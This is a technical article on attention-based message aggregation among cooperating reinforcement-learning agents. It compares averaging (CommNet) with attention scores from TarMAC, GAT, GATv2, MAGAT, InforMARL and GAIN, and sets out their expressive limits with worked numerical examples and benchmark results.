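# Attention-weighted message aggregation among cooperating learning agents

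## How cooperating agents learn to exchange messages

Attention-weighted message aggregation is a technique in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs, or agents, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. The agents send each other messages, which are vectors of numbers produced by the sender's neural network, not text. Because the number of messages a receiver gets can vary, it uses an aggregation rule to combine them into one vector of fixed size before it can use them. An influential system from 2016 averaged the messages. With attention, each receiver instead takes a weighted average, giving each message a learned attention weight between 0 and 1. Most experiments use simulated teams, such as cars at a crossing, units in a battle game or small robots pushing a load.

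### The setting

In one example, several cars drive towards a crossing, and each can see only the few squares around it. They all choose simultaneously whether to move or brake, and a crash penalizes the whole group. The standard model for problems like this is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, which *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) describes in full. There are $n$ agents and a state $s$ that no agent observes directly. At each step, each agent $i$ picks an action $a_i$, and these form the joint action $\mathbf{a}$. The environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s,\mathbf{a},s')$. The team gets a single reward $R(s,\mathbf{a})$, and each agent gets its own observation $o_i$, whose probability depends on $\mathbf{a}$ and $s'$. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes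 later rewards count for less.

One observation rarely determines the state, so an agent chooses actions based on its history $h_i$, the record of its past actions and observations. Its policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ gives the probability of each action after that history. The goal is to find $n$ policies that together maximize the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the team's reward at step $t$.

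Decentralized control of several agents is much harder than controlling a single agent. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that the problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents when the number of steps is finite, which in practice means that the worst-case running time grows roughly doubly exponentially. In an example from Amato, four agents act for ten steps, each with four actions and five possible observations, and the number of possible joint policies has more than 23 million digits.

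In theory, communication removes much of this difficulty. Amato notes that if messages are instantaneous, free and noiseless, it is optimal for agents to share everything they observe, and the team can then plan as a single agent. But the joint observations and actions multiply with every agent added, so this soon becomes intractable. Real links, especially wireless ones, also have limited bandwidth, so Charalambous, Pappas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* that agents should send only what helps the task. The hope is that agents can learn which information does.

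### Learning from reward

Most algorithms in the area rest on a value function. $V(h)$ is the discounted reward to expect from history $h$ onwards under the current policy, and $Q(h,a)$ is the same quantity when the agent takes action $a$ first. Q-learning estimates $Q$ and picks the action with the highest estimate. After each step it moves the estimate towards what actually happened:

$$Q(h,a) \leftarrow Q(h,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(h',a') - Q(h,a)\big]$$

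Here $h'$ is the history one step later and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and one based on slightly more information. When a neural network computes $Q$, training reduces the square of that error by gradient descent.

Actor-critic methods keep two networks. The actor is the policy itself, with parameters $\psi$, and the critic estimates $V$. If an action turns out better than the critic predicted, the update makes it more likely:

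$$\psi \leftarrow \psi + \alpha\,\delta\,\nabla_\psi \log \pi(a \mid h), \qquad \delta = r + \gamma V(h') - V(h)$$

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common choice for training robot teams, belongs to this family.

Agents in a team usually run copies of one network, which is called parameter sharing. They still behave differently because their inputs differ, and designers often add an index number to each agent's input to help them specialize. Sharing speeds up learning because every agent's experience trains the same network, but it also makes it harder for agents to take on different roles. In *VMAS*, Bettini, Kortvelesy and colleagues (2022) placed two simulated robots in front of each other's goals in a symmetric space, where one had to pull aside for the other. The PPO variants in which the robots shared parameters but made separate decisions failed. Robots that didn't share parameters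 solved the task, as did a single central controller.

The other convention is centralized training with decentralized execution. As *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) defines it, the learning algorithm may use every agent's history and the true state, while each learned policy may use only its own agent's history. This suits training in a simulator, where all of this information is available. When agents communicate, the definition must be loosened slightly to let each agent act on the messages it receives as well as its own observations.

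### One time step

*A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge, 2026) fits twelve methods into one general cycle. If three predators with a short range of vision are hunting a prey on a grid, each predator first observes the squares around it. An encoder network turns this observation into a vector. If the encoder is recurrent, the vector also carries some memory of earlier steps. Each predator sends its vector to the predators it can reach, then aggregates the vectors it receives. Its policy network takes the result, often alongside the predator's own observation, and outputs an action. All the predators move at once, the environment returns a reward, and during training the loss is used to update the networks.

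A round consists of one send and one aggregation, and some methods run several rounds before any agent moves. If only one predator sees the prey, that predator's neighbours learn of it in the first round. Their neighbours can learn of it in the second, even when they are out of the first predator's range.

### How reward alone can train a message

Cooperating agents have to learn what their messages mean, because the meanings aren't set in advance. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) compared two ways for them to do this. In the first, the sender treats a message like any other action, trying one and seeing whether the reward goes up. This is difficult because a useful message doesn't raise the reward until the receiver has learned to use it, and the receiver gains nothing by learning to use messages that are still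 arbitrary.

Their second method connects the networks during training. The message is a real-valued output of the sender's network and feeds straight into the receiver's, so the receiver's error has a derivative with respect to the message. Backpropagation, the chain-rule procedure that trains any neural network, carries that derivative back to the sender. With $L_i$ the loss of receiver $i$, $c_i$ its aggregated input, $m_j$ the message from agent $j$ and $\theta_j$ the sender's parameters:

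$$\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial \theta_j} = \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial c_i}\,\frac{\partial c_i}{\partial m_j}\,\frac{\partial m_j}{\partial \theta_j}$$

The middle factor is the derivative of the aggregation, so the aggregation must be differentiable. Reward enters through the loss, and only the path from the loss back to the sender needs derivatives, so the environment doesn't have to be differentiable.

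An example from the same paper shows the difference. Agent 1 sees a random bit $s_1$ and sends one bit. Agent 2 sees its own random bit $s_2$ and picks a binary action $a_2$. The reward is $(-1)^{s_1+s_2+a_2}$, so agent 2 can only choose well if it knows $s_1$. Before the agents share a code, the average reward is 0 whichever message agent 1 sends, so trial and error gives it no reason to prefer one. The gradient also depends on what agent 2 saw and did, so its terms don't cancel. Flipping $s_1$ flips the sign of the reward, which reverses the direction in which the gradient pushes the message. As long as agent 2's network responds to the message, agent 1 drifts towards a code in which it sends different values for $s_1=0$ and $s_1=1$.

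The gradient method also did better on a larger problem, a game in which two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to work out the other's from one-bit messages. Agents trained by trial and error failed to learn, while those trained by the gradient method with shared parameters learned the best possible protocol.

### Averaging, and what it loses

A policy network expects an input of fixed size, but the number of incoming messages changes as cars arrive and leave, robots drift out of range or game units die. The messages also have no natural order. Laying them end to end in one long vector only works for a fixed number of agents in a fixed order. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, tried a baseline of this kind, in which one large network read all the agents' encoded observations. In a five-against-five combat game, using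 the simplest of their network types, it won 17.7% of games, compared with 34.2% for agents that didn't communicate.

Their own model, CommNet, averages. Each agent's message is its current internal vector, and receiver $i$ computes

$$c_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} m_j$$

and feeds $c_i$, together with its own internal vector, into the next layer of its network. The order of the messages makes no difference, and the result has the same size for any number of senders. Dividing by $n-1$ keeps its scale steady as agents come and go. (A variant averages only over agents within range.) CommNet won 44.5% of the same combat games, though with a standard deviation of 13.4 points over five runs.

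Now suppose that ten messages arrive and only one matters to the receiver. Averaging shrinks that message to a tenth of its size. If the other nine vary independently around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate, they add noise with standard deviation $0.3\sigma$. The signal-to-noise ratio is then a third of what it would be with only one irrelevant message. Giving the useful message a weight of 0.9 and splitting the remaining 0.1 equally among the others would raise this ratio 81-fold. Averaging also reduces the gradient that reaches the sender of the useful message to a tenth, because the middle factor in the chain rule above is now $1/(n-1)$.

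Averaging also gives everyone nearly the same input. Subtract the formula for receiver $k$ from the formula for receiver $i$ and almost everything cancels:

$$c_i - c_k = \frac{m_k - m_i}{n-1}$$

If each of eleven agents receives the average of the other ten agents' messages, the inputs to any two agents differ by a tenth of the difference between the messages those two sent. Averaging therefore cannot select one message for one agent and a different message for another.

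A receiver can recover who sent what from an average if senders write into different coordinates of the vector. CommNet learned to do something close to this in a lever game, where five agents drawn from a pool of 500 had to pull five different levers, each knowing only its own identity number. Trained on reward, they pulled 94% of the levers on average, against 59% for agents that couldn't communicate, though that baseline is weak because five agents choosing at random would pull about 67%. Senders can also learn to keep quiet. Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that most messages from trained cars at a crossing were close to zero. But a sender that goes quiet does so for everyone, which doesn't help when one receiver needs its message and the same message distracts the other nine. Averaging leaves selection to the senders, who don't know what each receiver needs, whereas attention lets the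 receiver do some of it.

### The recurring test tasks

In the original 2016 version of the traffic junction task, up to ten cars cross a four-way junction on a 14×14 grid. Each has a fixed route and two actions, gas and brake. Each collision carries a 10-point penalty, and every car adds a small penalty that grows with each step it has spent on the grid. An episode lasts 40 steps and counts as a failure if any cars collide. An easy version has two one-way roads, and a hard one has four linked junctions and up to 20 cars.

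Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, removed the cars' vision so that they had to rely on messages. CommNet's success rate then fell from 93.0% on the easy level to 54.3% on medium and 50.2% on hard. Their own system, IC3Net, also averages messages, but it scored 93.0%, 89.3% and 72.4%. IC3Net normally has a learned gate that lets an agent stay silent, but they fixed the gate open for this task. The two systems still differed in their rewards, because each IC3Net car learned from its own reward and the CommNet cars learned from the group's. Much of CommNet's drop therefore seems to come from credit assignment, the difficulty of working out whose action earned the reward, rather than from averaging. A comparison of attention with averaging on this task has to hold the reward scheme fixed.

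**Predator-prey** refers to several different games. In Singh and colleagues' version, three to ten predators with limited vision search a grid for one prey that never moves. Each predator loses 0.05 reward per step until it reaches the prey, and in the cooperative setting it then gains more for each teammate that joins it. *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2020) has three prey that move faster than the predators, so no predator can catch one alone. This requires constant coordination among whichever predators are close, whereas predators in the first game mostly need to share the prey's location once.

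MAgent is a grid world that can hold more than a thousand agents, and in its battle game two large teams fight each other. It is useful here mainly for its scale, because the case against averaging messages gets stronger as their number grows.

In StarCraft micromanagement tasks, each agent controls one unit in a fight, with no economy to run. The usual benchmark is the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, which uses StarCraft II. Some earlier work used the older Brood War, including a task in which ten marines have to find and kill three stronger enemies. Amato describes the StarCraft II benchmark as nearly fully observable. If that's right, messages can add little information, and a small gain from attention there would be weak evidence of how useful attention is.

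**VMAS robot tasks.** VMAS simulates simple robots in two dimensions and came with twelve scenarios. In Transport, robots push a package too heavy for one of them. In Wheel they turn a heavy bar to a target speed, and in Balance they lift a ball on a loose plank against gravity. When Bettini and colleagues tested PPO variants without messages, all of them solved Balance and none solved Wheel. Only the variant in which each robot learned from its own observations with shared parameters reached the optimum on Transport. The other variants had a component that took in all the robots' observations joined end to end, and Bettini and colleagues attribute the failures to the size of that input. They also note that Balance was easy largely because the robots could observe so much. Experimenters can remove those observations to create a need for messages, so scores on a VMAS task are comparable only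 when the robots observe the same things.

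## Computing the weight given to each incoming message

CommNet gives every incoming message the same share, whoever sent it and whoever reads it. An attention mechanism computes the shares. For each receiver $i$ and sender $j$ it produces a score $e_{ij}$, which can be any real number, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

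The sums run over all the agents whose messages reach $i$, and the value $v_j$ is the content that sender $j$ passes on. (The $\alpha$ without subscripts in the previous section was a learning rate.) The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights sum to 1. The weights depend only on differences between scores, since $\alpha_{ij}/\alpha_{ik} = \exp(e_{ij}-e_{ik})$. A sender whose score is 1 higher than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight.

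Methods differ mainly in the formula they use to compute the score. Only some formulas allow two receivers to give the most weight to different senders.

### TarMAC: keys and queries

Das, Gervet and colleagues (2019), in *TarMAC*, let both ends of the link influence the weight. Each sender's network outputs a message in two parts, a key $k_j$ (their word is "signature") and a value $v_j$. Each receiver computes a query $q_i$ from its own internal vector. The score is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length $d$:

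$$e_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

In most of the experiments, keys and queries had 16 numbers and values had 32. Every agent broadcasts its key and value to the whole team, and the receivers use them at the next time step.

The division keeps the softmax from concentrating the weight on too few messages early in training. If the entries of a query and a key vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, their dot product has a standard deviation of $\sqrt d$, which is 4 for 16 entries. When two scores differ by 4, one message gets about 55 times the weight of the other, so without the division an untrained receiver would often give nearly all its weight to one arbitrary message.

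In TarMAC, a message's key can describe the kind of agent that should pay attention, and agents don't address each other by name. Das and colleagues give the example of a message for cars travelling from west to east, as opposed to a message for car 2. In one of their tasks, four agents search a grid of coloured shapes, each for its own target. During one episode, agent 2 passed over a blue shape, and agent 4, which was looking for blue, began to give agent 2's messages a high weight. Das and colleagues think agent 2's key probably encoded the colour it saw, while its value carried the coordinates.

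This kind of attention saves no bandwidth, because a receiver needs a message's key before it can compute the weight. Every message has to arrive, including those that end up with a weight of 0.001.

### A worked example

Suppose a receiver has the query $(2,0)$ and gets three messages, with keys of length 2 and single numbers as values.

| Sender | Key | Value | Dot product | Score | exp(score) | Weight |
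|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 10 | 4 | 2.83 | 16.92 | 0.768 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 1.41 | 4.11 | 0.187 |
| 3 | (0, 2) | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.045 |

The weights are about 0.77, 0.19 and 0.05, and the aggregate is about 8.3. A teammate with the query $(0,2)$ receives the same three messages, but its weights are in the reverse order, so its aggregate is about −0.3. Plain averaging would give both agents 4.

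No query gives Sender 2 more weight than both other senders. Its key is the midpoint of their keys, so its score is always the average of their scores, which can't exceed the larger of the two. Its weight is at most a third, which it reaches when all three scores are equal. More generally, a sender can get more weight than every other sender for some query only if its key is not a weighted average of the other keys.

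In *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021) prove that dot-product scores can rank any chosen sender first for each receiver as long as the agents' internal vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. For vectors that aren't, they give a counterexample much like the one above. They don't expect this limit to do much harm, because a node usually has few neighbours and some may never need to come first. That seems right for small teams, because keys of 16 numbers have more than enough dimensions for a few agents' keys to be linearly independent.

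### Attending to oneself, and several heads

TarMAC's sum includes the receiver's own previous message, so an agent can give weight to that message too. Das and colleagues found that this improved performance, especially when an agent had already reached its goal and only had to stay there. Such an agent no longer needed its teammates' messages, although they could still use the ones it sent. By the end of the episode described above, all four agents had reached their targets and gave most of the weight to their own messages.

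Suppose the receiver in the worked example also has a message of its own, with key $(4,0)$. Its score is 5.66, and the exponential of that score is about 286, compared with 22 for the other three messages together. The receiver's own message then gets 93% of the weight. The other three share the remaining 7%, and softmax never reduces their weights to zero.

One set of weights can only produce one blend. If the receiver needed both the 10 from sender 1 and the −2 from sender 3, giving each a weight of 0.5 would produce 4, from which it could recover neither. This is why many systems use several attention heads. Each head has its own learned parameters and computes its own weights over the same messages, and the receiver joins the $P$ results end to end:

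$$c_i = \big[\,c_i^{(1)} \,\|\, c_i^{(2)} \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, c_i^{(P)}\,\big]$$

With two heads, one head can put nearly all its weight on sender 1 and the other on sender 3. The receiver then gets 10 and −2 as separate numbers.

### The additive score, and why all receivers agree

Many multi-agent systems take their score from graph attention networks (GATs), which Veličković and colleagues introduced in 2018 for data such as citation networks. Let $x_i$ be agent $i$'s internal vector. The score is

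$$e_{ij} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(a^\top [\,W x_i \,\|\, W x_j\,]\big)$$

where $W$ is a learned matrix and $a$ a learned vector. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small slope, say 0.2. The value that sender $j$ passes on is $W x_j$.

The formula looks as if it compares the receiver with the sender, but Brody and colleagues prove that it hardly does. Split $a$ into the half $a_1$ that multiplies $W x_i$ and the half $a_2$ that multiplies $W x_j$. Then

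$$e_{ij} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}(r_i + s_j), \qquad r_i = a_1^\top W x_i, \quad s_j = a_2^\top W x_j$$

The number $s_j$ depends only on the sender. If two senders have $s_j > s_k$, adding the same $r_i$ to both preserves their order, and so does applying LeakyReLU, which is increasing. Softmax gives the higher score the higher weight, so $\alpha_{ij} > \alpha_{ik}$ for every receiver $i$ that hears both senders. All receivers therefore rank the senders identically, which Brody and colleagues call static attention.

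The receiver can change only how sharply the weights fall off down that shared ranking. Suppose three senders have $s = 3, 2, 1$ and LeakyReLU's negative slope is 0.2. A receiver with $r_i = 0$ gives them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. For a receiver with $r_i = -10$, all three sums are negative, so LeakyReLU shrinks the gaps between them to a fifth of their size, and the weights are 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27. Without LeakyReLU, $r_i$ would cancel in the softmax and all receivers would have exactly the same weights.

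Extra heads help a bit. Each head has its own ranking, but all receivers still share it.

Whether agents can share one ranking of senders depends on the task. When predators are looking for a single prey that never moves, the predator that has found it is the most useful sender for all the others, so a shared ranking is fine. At a crossing, each car needs to hear from the cars it might hit, which are different for each car. For graphs in general, Brody and colleagues suggest that GAT is enough if some nodes are influential for all the others, and that otherwise the score has to depend on the pair of nodes.

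### GATv2

Their fix, GATv2, uses the same ingredients in a different order:

$$e_{ij} = a^\top\, \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(W [\,x_i \,\|\, x_j\,]\big)$$

$W$ now mixes the receiver's and sender's vectors before the nonlinearity, and $a$ comes after it. This makes the scoring function a small neural network with one hidden layer, which can respond to combinations of the two vectors.

A team might have two roles, coded as $x = 1$ and $x = -1$, in which each agent should listen to senders with its own role. GAT can't do this with one head, because the same role would rank higher for every receiver. GATv2 needs two hidden units, one computing LeakyReLU of $x_i - x_j$ and the other of $x_j - x_i$. With a slope of 0.2, they add up to $0.8\,|x_i - x_j|$. Setting $a = (-1,-1)$ gives a score of 0 when the roles match and −1.6 when they differ. If an agent has one sender of each role, the matching sender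 gets 83% of the weight, and increasing the magnitude of $a$ would raise that share.

Brody and colleagues prove the general result that, for any finite set of agent vectors and any choice of one sender for each receiver, some $W$ and $a$ make every receiver give its chosen sender the largest weight. The proof defines a function that equals 1 on the chosen pairs and 0 on all others, then uses the fact that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function. This shows that suitable parameters exist if the hidden layer is large enough, but not that training will find them.

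"How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?" compares GAT and GATv2 on a lookup problem. Each graph had $k$ nodes with an attribute and a value, and $k$ other nodes with only an attribute. For each node without a value, the model had to find the value of the node with the same attribute. GAT with one head couldn't fit even the training data for any $k$ tested. With eight heads, it fit the training data but did poorly on new graphs. GATv2 with one head reached 100% accuracy on both the training data and new graphs, even with $k=100$.

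Brody and colleagues designed that problem to expose the flaw, and the differences on ordinary data are much smaller. On a large citation network, the best GATv2 classified 71.9% of papers correctly and the best GAT 71.6%. On two link-prediction datasets, a network without attention beat both. Brody and colleagues suspect that choosing between neighbours helps mainly when a node has many of them, but they left testing this to future work. If they are right, teams in which each agent hears three or four others would gain little from it.

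### What MAGIC's published code computes

MAGIC, which Niu, Paleja and Gombolay published in 2021, is a multi-agent system that also learns which agents should exchange messages. Its attention layer, in the file *gnn_layers.py*, computes one number for each receiver and one for each sender, adds the two for each pair and applies LeakyReLU. This is the original GAT score, so within a head all receivers rank the senders identically. The learned graph partly offsets this. If it removes the link from the top-ranked sender to one receiver, that receiver gives the most weight to the next sender in the ranking.

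The code also treats missing links in an unusual way. A common approach is to leave unlinked senders out of the softmax. MAGIC's layer sets their scores to 0, runs the softmax over the whole team and sets their weights to 0 afterwards. Since $\exp(0)=1$, each missing sender still adds 1 to the denominator. In a team of five, suppose a receiver has two incoming links with scores of 2 and 1. The weights are

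$$\frac{7.39}{7.39+2.72+3} = 0.56 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{2.72}{7.39+2.72+3} = 0.21$$

The two weights sum to 0.77, and the remaining 0.23 is not applied to any message. The `normalize` setting rescales the weights to 0.73 and 0.27 so that they sum to 1, but it is off by default. With it off, the same two links in a team of twenty would have a total weight of only 0.36, because the eighteen missing senders add to the denominator. The layer's aggregates are therefore likely to shrink if it is trained on a small team and run on a large one.

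By default, the layer joins the heads' outputs end to end. It can also average them, which would turn the 10 and −2 from the earlier example back into 4.

### MAGAT: scoring the content of the message

Li, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Message-Aware Graph Attention Networks for Large-Scale Multi-Robot Path Planning*, studied robots that cross a grid to their own destinations and communicate only within a fixed distance. A robot in their setting doesn't know who sent a message, so it has to work out the weight from the contents. Their system, MAGAT, uses

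$$e_{ij} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(x_i^\top W x_j\big)$$

where $x_j$ is the feature vector that sender $j$'s network has extracted from its surroundings. Written out, $x_i^\top W x_j$ is a sum over all pairs of one receiver feature and one sender feature, each multiplied by its own learned number in $W$. One pair could be "my goal is to the east" and "I am heading west". GAT's score also depends on the content, but only through the single number $s_j$, which means the same to every receiver.

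Any such $W$ can be split into two matrices, one that turns $x_i$ into a query and one that turns $x_j$ into a key. So MAGAT's score belongs to the same family as TarMAC's. The difference is that MAGAT derives the key from the features its agents already send, while a TarMAC agent sends a key alongside its value.

MAGAT can also pass messages over several hops. A message that reaches a robot through one intermediary is weighted by the product of the weights on the two links, so link weights of 0.5 and 0.4 give it a weight of 0.2. Each number of hops has its own learned matrix. The matrix for zero hops applies to the robot's own features, so they enter the result without taking a share of the weight given to messages.

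Li and colleagues also tried the original GAT score in the same system, and their own score did better. They attributed this to GAT using one matrix both to compute the scores and to transform the content, while their version uses separate matrices. A proof that Brody and colleagues published a year later suggests another explanation, that GAT forced all the robots to share a ranking. The comparison changed both things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

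### Adding distance to the score

A message from a robot two squares away often matters more than the same message from across the map. The scores above can reflect this only if the agents' vectors include their positions. Some systems therefore attach information, called an edge feature, to the link between two agents.

InforMARL, which Nayak, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Intelligent Information Aggregation*, built for navigation, adds the distance between the two ends to the key:

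$$e_{ij} = \frac{(W_3 x_i)^\top (W_4 x_j + W_5\, \mathrm{dist}_{ij})}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Multiplying this out gives the usual match between query and key, plus the distance times $(W_3 x_i)^\top W_5$. This last factor depends on the receiver, which gives more weight to nearby senders if the factor is negative and to distant ones if it is positive. For example, let the query be $(2,0)$, let two senders both have the key $(2,0)$, and let $W_5$ be $(-1,0)$. If the senders are at distances 1 and 3, their scores are 1.41 and −1.41, and the nearer one gets 94% of the weight instead of the half it would get without the distance term.

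InforMARL's graph contains obstacles and goals as well as agents, with a link wherever an agent is within sensing range. Only links between agents carry messages. A link from an obstacle stands for what the agent senses about it, but both kinds go through the same softmax, so a teammate's message competes for weight with a nearby wall. The layer then adds the receiver's own features through a separate matrix:

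$$x_i' = W_1 x_i + \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, W_2 x_j$$

InforMARL stacks several such layers, which amounts to several rounds of messages.

In InforMARL the distance affects how much weight a message gets, but not what the message contributes. Jain, Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, put it in both places. Their system is an improved MAGAT called MAGAT+. For each link, a small network processes the relative position and the Manhattan distance (the number of grid steps between the two agents) into a vector $w_{ji}$, and then

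$$e_{ij} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(x_i^\top(\Theta_n x_j + \Theta_e w_{ji})\big), \qquad c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\big(W_n x_j + W_e w_{ji}\big)$$

Here $\Theta_n$, $\Theta_e$, $W_n$ and $W_e$ are learned matrices. The aggregate can carry both the fact that an agent is heading west and the fact that it is two squares to the receiver's right. The original MAGAT had no edge features, and Jain and colleagues report that adding them improved the model. MAGAT+ also stacks three attention layers instead of MAGAT's one.

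### Weights that sum to 1

A softmax over the incoming messages produces weights that always sum to 1, so a receiver cannot ignore every message at once. If three irrelevant messages arrive, lowering all three scores by the same amount does not change the weights, because they depend only on the differences between scores. If a receiver has only one neighbour, that neighbour's message gets a weight of exactly 1 whatever its score, so the score has no effect on the output and receives no gradient.

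Self-attention lets the receiver avoid giving weight to irrelevant messages by putting it on its own message instead. InforMARL and MAGAT+ use separate matrices for the receiver's own features, which is less effective. This preserves what the agent already knows, but irrelevant messages still come in at full strength, and later layers have to learn to discount them. MAGIC's layer can also give a receiver's incoming messages little total weight, as long as `normalize` is off. For example, in a team of five, a receiver whose only link has a score of −1 gives that message a weight of 0.08.

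The weighted average preserves the proportions of incoming messages but loses their counts. A receiver that hears one report with value 10 gives it a weight of 1 and gets 10. If it hears three identical reports, each has a weight of one third, and it still gets 10. More generally, if every distinct message occurs $k$ times as often, the numerator and denominator of the weighted average both grow by a factor of $k$, so the result doesn't change. Three reports of "clear" and one of "blocked" therefore produce the same aggregate as six and two, but a different aggregate from one of each.

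Attention takes a weighted average of the incoming messages, so the result does not show how many agents sent the same message. This could hurt a unit that needs to know whether one teammate or five are under attack. It also matters when reports are noisy, because three agents that agree are better evidence than one. CommNet has the same limit because it divides by the number of messages.

*Improving Attention Mechanism in Graph Neural Networks via Cardinality Preservation* (Zhang and Xie, 2019) proves that if two receivers have different vectors, or hear messages in different proportions, some choice of attention parameters separates them. No score function lets attention tell apart receivers that match in both respects. *Expressive Attentional Communication Learning using Graph Neural Networks* (Chong, 2024) extends the proof to layers that first multiply the messages by a full-rank matrix.

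Both proofs count the receiver's own vector among the inputs, so the limit is milder than it sounds. Suppose a receiver attends to itself and all scores are equal. One neighbour gets half the weight, while three identical neighbours get three quarters between them, so the aggregate changes as long as the receiver's own value differs from theirs. The count is lost completely only if the receiver's own vector is duplicated too, as it would be in a group of agents that all see the same thing. Edge features also help because they distinguish identical messages sent from different distances.

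Zhang and Xie propose two repairs. One adds an unweighted sum of the messages to the weighted average, and the other multiplies the weighted average by something that depends on the number of messages. In their simplest forms these are

$$c_i = \sum_j (\alpha_{ij} + 1)\, v_j \qquad\text{and}\qquad c_i = n_i \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

where $n_i$ is the number of messages. For one and then three reports of 10, the first formula gives 20 and 40, and the second gives 10 and 30. In a test where a network had to say whether each node of a graph belonged to a triangle, a trainable version of the additive repair raised GAT's accuracy from 78.4% to 91.3%. The price is that the size of the aggregate now grows with the number of neighbours, which is what CommNet's division was there to prevent. A policy trained with five teammates might behave badly with fifty.

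### GAIN on StarCraft

Chong's Graph Attention Isomorphism Network (GAIN) combines the additive repair with GATv2's score, which removes both the shared ranking and the counting limit. Chong proves that GAIN can distinguish graphs as well as the Weisfeiler–Leman test, which repeatedly recolours each node according to its own colour and the collection of its neighbours' colours. Two research groups proved in 2019 that no network that passes messages between neighbours can do better than this test unless its inputs contain extra information.

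Chong compared GAIN with four other aggregation layers, including GAT and GATv2, in the same simple communication system on 23 maps of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge. On 13 maps all five versions won every game. On most of the others the differences were small compared with the spread between training runs. The exception was a map where three allied units face five enemies, on which GAIN won 92.5% of games, GATv2 40.6% and GAT 21.9%. These figures average the best result from each of five runs.

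This result is hard to attribute to counting. GIN, another of the layers tested, also preserves counts because it sums the messages without attention, but it won only 40.6%. CommNet, which averages, won 100% on the same map in Chong's experiments, and MAGIC won 96.9% with its original GAT score. There are also only three allies to count. The four other layers' scores on this map had standard deviations of 40 to 54 points between runs, so GAIN may have done well because it trained more reliably. GATv2 also did not consistently outperform GAT across the 23 maps. Units in this benchmark can see a lot for themselves, so these results don't settle whether the limits matter in tasks that depend more on messages.

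### Agents that look the same

Some limits remain however the agents compute their weights. Morris, Barrett and Pretorius (2022), in *Universally Expressive Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two agents get the same output if they share a network, have the same observation and occupy matching positions in the communication graph. Two positions match if the agents can be relabelled so that these two swap places and the graph stays the same. The outputs are the same because in every round both agents send the same message, receive the same collection of messages and compute the same weights. Extra rounds or attention heads therefore don't help if the task needs one of them to go left and the other right.

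Morris and colleagues examine two remedies that change the agents' observations but not the aggregation. One gives each agent a unique identity number, and the other adds random noise to what it observes. They prove that with either remedy, a message-passing network can approximate any function that distinguishes agents only by their inputs, and can also assign different actions to agents that would otherwise be identical. With noise, this holds with a probability as close to 1 as desired. As with GATv2, the proofs establish only that suitable parameters exist. Learning may be slow with identity numbers, because the network must handle every possible assignment of them.

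Both remedies were tested on six systems, including TarMAC and MAGIC. In one task, four drones with the same view of a uniform field had to spread out and find a hidden target. When the drones always took their most probable action, identity numbers cut TarMAC's average search from 13.7 steps to 11.0, and MAGIC's from 13.3 to 11.8. Drones that sampled their actions from their policy could separate to some extent without either remedy, because their random choices differed and each drone saw its own last action, so its memory diverged from the others'.

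In a second task, ten robots had to push either one large box or two small ones, and the Weisfeiler–Leman test can't distinguish the two communication graphs. Replacing a quarter of each observation with noise raised the share of boxes cleared from 0.60 to 0.96 for DGN, whose robots communicate only with those nearby, and from 0.96 to almost 1 for MAGIC. TarMAC's increase from 0.63 to 0.68 was within the margin of error.

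The noise could greatly reduce performance on ordinary tasks. In predator-prey, the same amount of noise cut MAGIC's success rate from 0.89 to 0.45, while identity numbers left it at 0.89. Identity numbers seem the safer default, though Morris and colleagues don't recommend either remedy for every task.

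## Choosing which agents exchange messages

An attention weight depends on how many messages compete for it. Suppose a receiver gets $n$ messages, and one of them scores 3 higher than the others, which all tie. Its weight is

$$\alpha = \frac{e^{3}}{e^{3} + n - 1}$$

If one message scores 3 higher than the others, which all score the same, softmax gives it a weight of 0.83 among 5 messages, 0.29 among 50 and 0.04 among 500. Its lead is the same in each case, but every additional message receives some of the weight. To keep a weight of 0.83 among 50 messages, it would need a lead of 5.5.

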